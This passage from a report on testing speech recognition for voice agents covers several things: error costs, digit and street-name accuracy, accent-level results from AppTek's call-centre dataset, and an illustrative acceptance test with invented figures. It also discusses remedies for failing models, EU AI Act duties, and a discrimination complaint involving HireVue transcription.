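The right transcript also depends on the reader. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how they wanted a recogniser to transcribe their speech, and all six preferred to leave out fillers, word fragments and repetitions. A speech pathologist tracking a patient's recovery may need all of those. The choice between including and omitting them also changed the ranking of the six services in the audit.

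The expected cost of errors can be estimated with

$$\text{cost} = N p\,[\,d\,C_{\text{caught}} + (1 - d)\,C_{\text{missed}}\,]$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $p$ is the share that the system gets wrong, and $d$ is the chance that someone catches a mistake. $C_{\text{caught}}$ and $C_{\text{missed}}$ are the costs of a mistake that someone catches and one that nobody does.

Suppose a voice agent takes 1,000 changes of address a week and gets 5% wrong. A missed mistake costs £40 and a caught one £1 (all these figures are invented). If nobody checks, the mistakes cost £2,000 a week. A better model that gets 4% wrong would reduce this to £1,600. If the agent instead keeps the old model but reads each address back, and callers catch 80% of the mistakes, the cost falls to £440.

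The average cost of transcription errors is a poor basis for approving a model when a rare mistake could injure someone. For medical notes, a company also needs a limit on how often serious mistakes occur.

### Names and numbers

A voice agent usually needs every digit of an account number to be right. If it recognizes each digit correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will get a ten-digit number right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

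| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit numbers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

In practice, errors cluster in noisy calls and among certain speakers. For the same accuracy per digit, clustered errors leave more numbers entirely correct than evenly spread errors would, but the system gets some callers' numbers wrong every time, even when they repeat them. A test should therefore measure how often the entire number is correct and report the results for each group of speakers.

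Voice Code Bench, which joined the Open ASR Leaderboard in December 2026, tests whether models correctly transcribe values that have to be right, such as email addresses, dates, file paths and amounts of money. It contains 1,482 of these values in 300 recordings of workplace speech. Zhong and Bezzam report that Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a word error rate of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. A company that compared only word error rates would have missed that Parakeet lost about 314 values and Whisper about 188.

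Each recording contains about five values. If errors were independent, Whisper would get all five right in about half of the recordings and Parakeet in about 30%. These figures may be too high for software that needs the exact characters. A language model judges each value and gives credit if it can be recovered from the transcript, for example when the recogniser spells out a symbol in words, which the software would still have to convert.

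Names cause similar trouble. Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition* cites a transcript in which "Yamato" became "Amado" and "Sakhalin" became "saccline". The sentences still read well, and such mistakes would barely raise the average error rate.

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested how well speech recognisers transcribe street names. They asked 78 people in the United States to record 29 San Francisco street names in short sentences such as "I'm on Alemany", then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on the recordings. The paper gives an average error rate of 44% on the names, while Together AI's summary of the work, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives 39%. The scoring accepted some alternative spellings, such as "Servantes" for "Cervantes", which means many of the errors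 were not just unusual spellings. The largest Whisper model had a general word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong.

The models were right 64% of the time for people who spoke only English as their primary language and 46% of the time for people with a different primary language. The size of this 18-point gap is uncertain because the two groups had only 19 and 10 members. Mistakes sent the second group an average of 2.40 miles off course, compared with 1.26 miles for the first. Together AI estimates that the extra driving costs about $4 per mistake for a taxi. The same mistake could be fatal if the caller needed an ambulance.

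Along with names and numbers, a company should test the ordinary words that language learners use to say they are lost. When Cumbal and colleagues listed the words that recognisers most often got wrong in Swedish conversations, "understand" and "repeat" were common errors only for non-native speakers. A voice agent that mishears "I don't understand" may carry on as if nothing were wrong.

### AppTek's call-centre dialogues

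Few public test sets resemble customer service calls. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does, for which the speech technology company AppTek recorded 156 people acting out calls between agents and customers. The 128.6 hours of speech cover 14 English accents and 16 topics, including banking, energy and insurance. The speakers chose a topic in advance but had no script, and they used invented names and account details. AppTek made the recordings specifically for testing and hadn't published them before, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

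Beck and colleagues tested 12 openly available models, none of them a plain wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser. The table shows word error rates for four models on some of the accents, after a program called Silero cut the calls into segments.

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Parakeet v3 | Canary-Qwen | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| General American | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% |
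| African American | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| British | 9.2% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| Welsh | 9.5% | 10.7% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 20.1% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 15.0% |

Qwen3-ASR has the lowest average error rate, but it makes more than twice as many errors on Scottish callers as on Australian ones, and two of the other models do better on Indian callers. All four models make far more errors on British accents than on General American, so a test on American speech would lead a British company to expect too few errors.

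How the software splits calls into segments can affect accuracy as much as the speaker's accent. Whisper large-v3 had an average error rate of 10.7% when people marked the segments by hand, 15.0% with Silero, and 42.9% with fixed 30-second segments. Qwen3-ASR's rate stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% whatever the method. A company should therefore test the whole system it plans to run, including the segmenter.

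These results are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they can't replace a company's own test. Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, and 78% of the recordings come from quiet homes. The speakers were also acting, whereas real customers may be upset or in a hurry. An older test of commercial systems on real calls, reported in VentureBeat's *Researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems*, found word error rates above 13% in every industry and as high as 23.31%. The rates were highest on booking and telecom calls, possibly because these contain many dates, prices and names. Those systems are now out of date, but such details are still hard to recognise.

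### An acceptance test for a call centre

Suppose a British energy supplier wants a voice agent to take account numbers and meter readings. Of the words its customers speak, 70% are in an English accent, 15% Scottish, 10% Welsh and 5% Indian. The company, its customers and the limits and results below are invented to illustrate the method.

The supplier can first reweight AppTek's results to match its customers, using AppTek's "British" group for the English accents. For Qwen3-ASR, this gives

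$$0.70 \times 9.2 + 0.15 \times 11.1 + 0.10 \times 9.5 + 0.05 \times 10.3 = 9.6\%$$

which is higher than the published average of 8.3%. The same calculation gives 10.4% for Canary-Qwen, 10.6% for Parakeet and 16.5% for Whisper. The first three are close enough that the supplier should test them all on its own recordings.

The supplier asks customers for consent to record them and test with the recordings. It recruits 40 people for each of the four accents. Each person calls the company's real phone line twice, once from a quiet room and once from a noisy place where they might normally call, such as a kitchen or a bus stop. Because the same people make both calls, the noise groups need no extra speakers. The calls last five minutes each and produce about 27 hours of audio in total.

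During each call, the person describes a problem in their own words and reads out five invented account numbers. Using invented numbers protects the person's privacy and ensures that the supplier knows the correct ones. The test has 200 numbers for each combination of accent and noise level.

People who know the accents should write the reference transcripts, and someone else should check them. AppTek used a recogniser to flag the 10% of segments where its output differed most clearly from the transcriber's. About 40% of these contained minor mistakes. The people who rechecked them did not see the recogniser's version, so it couldn't influence them.

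A test needs enough speakers to show whether the model meets the required word error rate (WER). Suppose the model's WER on Scottish callers is 14%, and the standard deviation across speakers is 8 points. With 40 speakers, the 95% confidence interval is about ± 2.5 points, so the true rate could be as high as 16.5%. With ten speakers, as in some of AppTek's groups, the interval is about ± 5 points, and the true rate could be 19%. If the supplier's limit is 18%, the model passes with 40 speakers, but the result with ten is inconclusive.

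**Limits.** The supplier sets its limits before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite model.

| Measure | Illustrative limit | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, weighted by customers' accents | at most 12% | 10.4% | Pass |
| WER in quiet, worst accent, upper end of interval | at most 18% | 16.5% | Pass |
| WER in noise, worst accent, upper end of interval | at most 25% | 27% | Fail |
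| Whole account numbers right at first attempt, all callers | at least 90% | 92% | Pass |
| Whole account numbers right at first attempt, worst group | at least 85% | 78% | Fail |
| "Stop", "no" and requests for a person recognised, worst group | at least 98% | 98.5% | Pass |

The model passes on both averages but fails for Scottish callers in noisy places. With eight groups, the worst one will look bad partly by chance, so the supplier might record another 40 Scottish speakers before rejecting the model. The supplier should not drop the group from the test or merge it with a larger one.

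Once a model has passed its tests, it can transcribe live calls in a trial while staff continue to handle them. The software logs what it would have done, and the supplier compares this with what staff did. The software can then take a small share of calls, with a person ready to step in.

The trial has to be large enough to detect rare, serious mistakes. If the agent handles $n$ calls from different people without opening a wrong account, the true rate is probably below $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95% interval). To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the supplier needs about 600 calls without such a mistake. A trial of 50 calls without one only shows that the rate is below about 6%.

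After launch, the supplier should regularly transcribe a random sample of calls and score the model's accuracy for each group of callers. Complaints aren't enough, because many people who can't get through will hang up without complaining. The company can also track how often callers repeat themselves, ask for a person or end the call early.

Each software update needs a new test. In AppTek's comparison, moving from Whisper large-v2 to large-v3 lowered the average error rate from 16.0% to 15.0%, and the rate for Indian callers fell from 33.0% to 11.9%. But the rate rose for seven of the 14 accents, including from 14.2% to 16.6% for British callers and from 16.2% to 19.1% for South African callers. A supplier that checked only the average could have approved an update that made the service worse for customers with those accents.

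The voice agent should read every account number back and transfer the caller to a person after, say, two failed attempts. Callers also need a way to reach a person without speaking, such as pressing zero, because the model may mishear "agent" too. The voice agent can pass on what it has heard so far, marked as unconfirmed, so callers don't have to start again.

### When a model fails the test

The right response depends on where the errors occur. If the model fails for one accent or type of noise, fine-tuning it on matching speech may be enough. Errors on a known list of names can be easier to fix. Zhou and colleagues improved a small Whisper model by training it on fewer than 1,000 synthetic clips of street names. They first tried to clone accented voices, but the text-to-speech program replaced the accents with American or British ones. They then used it to generate sentences in other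 languages that contained an English street name, such as "Estoy en Washington", and cut out the name. For people whose primary language wasn't English, the training increased accuracy on real recordings by nearly 60% relative to the original model, according to the paper's summary, and its detailed results show an even larger gain.

Most of this improvement seems to come from learning the particular names. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on one set of street names and tested it on another, overall accuracy barely changed, although the speakers with the worst results did benefit. The method is therefore better suited to a taxi company that can download every street name in its city than to a bank that has to recognise any surname.

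An adapted model has to pass the whole test again, including on the groups it handled well before. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on British regional speech for use in public services. These models had a higher WER than the original Whisper on the researchers' baseline recordings. Some of the extra errors were only differences in style, such as spacing and how times were written, so the researchers also had to read the errors to judge whether the models had become worse.

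If the model fails for most groups, replacing it is usually better than repairing it. In AppTek's test, the best and worst models differed by 7.7 percentage points on average, which is more than the improvement from many of the adaptation methods described earlier. Testing another model is also quick because the company already has the recordings.

A third option is to restrict what the model does. The energy supplier could use the model's transcripts for search and have customers enter account numbers on the keypad. Restricting who can use the service is riskier. If Scottish callers always have to wait for a person while others get instant answers, they get worse service because of the model's limitations, and treating people with a disability this way could break the law.

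Human review works best when the reviewer can hear the audio, has time to listen and knows which words matter. Checking every account number against the caller's name and postcode would catch many mistakes with little effort. Asking a busy clinician to approve a page of fluent text is much weaker protection. Organisations should not use the model's own confidence to choose which transcripts people check.

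### Reasons to keep a smaller self-supervised model

A company may want to keep its wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT recogniser even if a newer system makes fewer errors. One reason is privacy, since a model that runs on the company's own computers or the customer's phone doesn't have to send recordings to an outside supplier. Another is cost, since a large wav2vec 2.0 model takes up about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, compared with about 3 gigabytes for Whisper large. The wav2vec 2.0 model also produces all its letters in one pass, which helps with live captions.

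However, these are mostly advantages of small models that run locally, and many such models are not self-supervised. Whisper small, for example, is smaller than wav2vec 2.0 large and copes much better with accents. Parakeet v3 and the smaller version of Qwen3-ASR, with about 0.6 billion parameters each, both averaged 9.2% in AppTek's test. A company that needs to keep audio on its own machines should test these models as well.

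Self-supervised pretraining makes more sense when a company has many hours of its own recordings but few transcripts, or works in a language that other models handle badly. The company can continue pretraining on those recordings without the audio leaving its servers. A model with a high WER on conversation may also work well for a narrow task, such as a voice menu that can match the output against 20 commands. An older model kept for any reason should still meet the same limits on critical words and on the worst group.

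### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets no maximum word error rate. Its accuracy rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a speech product is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Software that transcribes job interviews and scores the candidates is high-risk, because the Act's Annex III lists employment uses such as evaluating job candidates and workers' performance. A tool that makes calls searchable is unlikely to be high-risk, but the call archive could become part of a high-risk system if a company starts using it to rate its staff.

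Under the accuracy rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include having a backup plan. For a voice agent, that could be handover to a person.

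These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that are already regulated, such as medical devices.

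Companies still have little guidance on what "appropriate" means. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the robustness provisions. For now, a company has to choose its own measures and be able to justify them. A documented acceptance test with results for each group would be much easier to defend than a LibriSpeech score.

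Two other changes already affect voice products. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. These include requiring developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Digital Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Grouping speakers by accent can involve data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this to companies that use those systems and to other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

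Discrimination law applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. According to Public Justice (2025), civil rights groups filed a complaint in March 2025, in Colorado and with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, against the software company Intuit and its video interview supplier, HireVue. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who was denied a promotion after several years at Intuit.

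The *Complaint of Discrimination* alleges that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to transcribe D.K.'s interview answers badly, which was likely to lower her score. It cites research in which speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also says that Intuit failed to provide the human captioning she had requested, and that her feedback included advice to "practice active listening". HireVue has denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

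The complaint also describes an earlier incident, closer to ordinary call-centre work, in which Intuit used software to check how closely its staff followed their scripts. The complaint says the software didn't recognise all of D.K.'s words and reported that she was departing from the script when she wasn't. Her managers said they couldn't correct the measure, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her highly. If this account is right, an error rate that would be harmless in a searchable archive was high enough to damage her performance record and change her job.

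Accurate transcripts would not remove every risk of this kind, because a scoring system can give someone a lower mark even if the recogniser got every word right. A University of Washington study from November 2026 provides evidence of bias in how speakers are scored. When a system scores transcripts, a company can separate this problem from transcription error by also having the system score accurate human transcripts of the same answers. Any gap between groups that remains can't be due to speech recognition.
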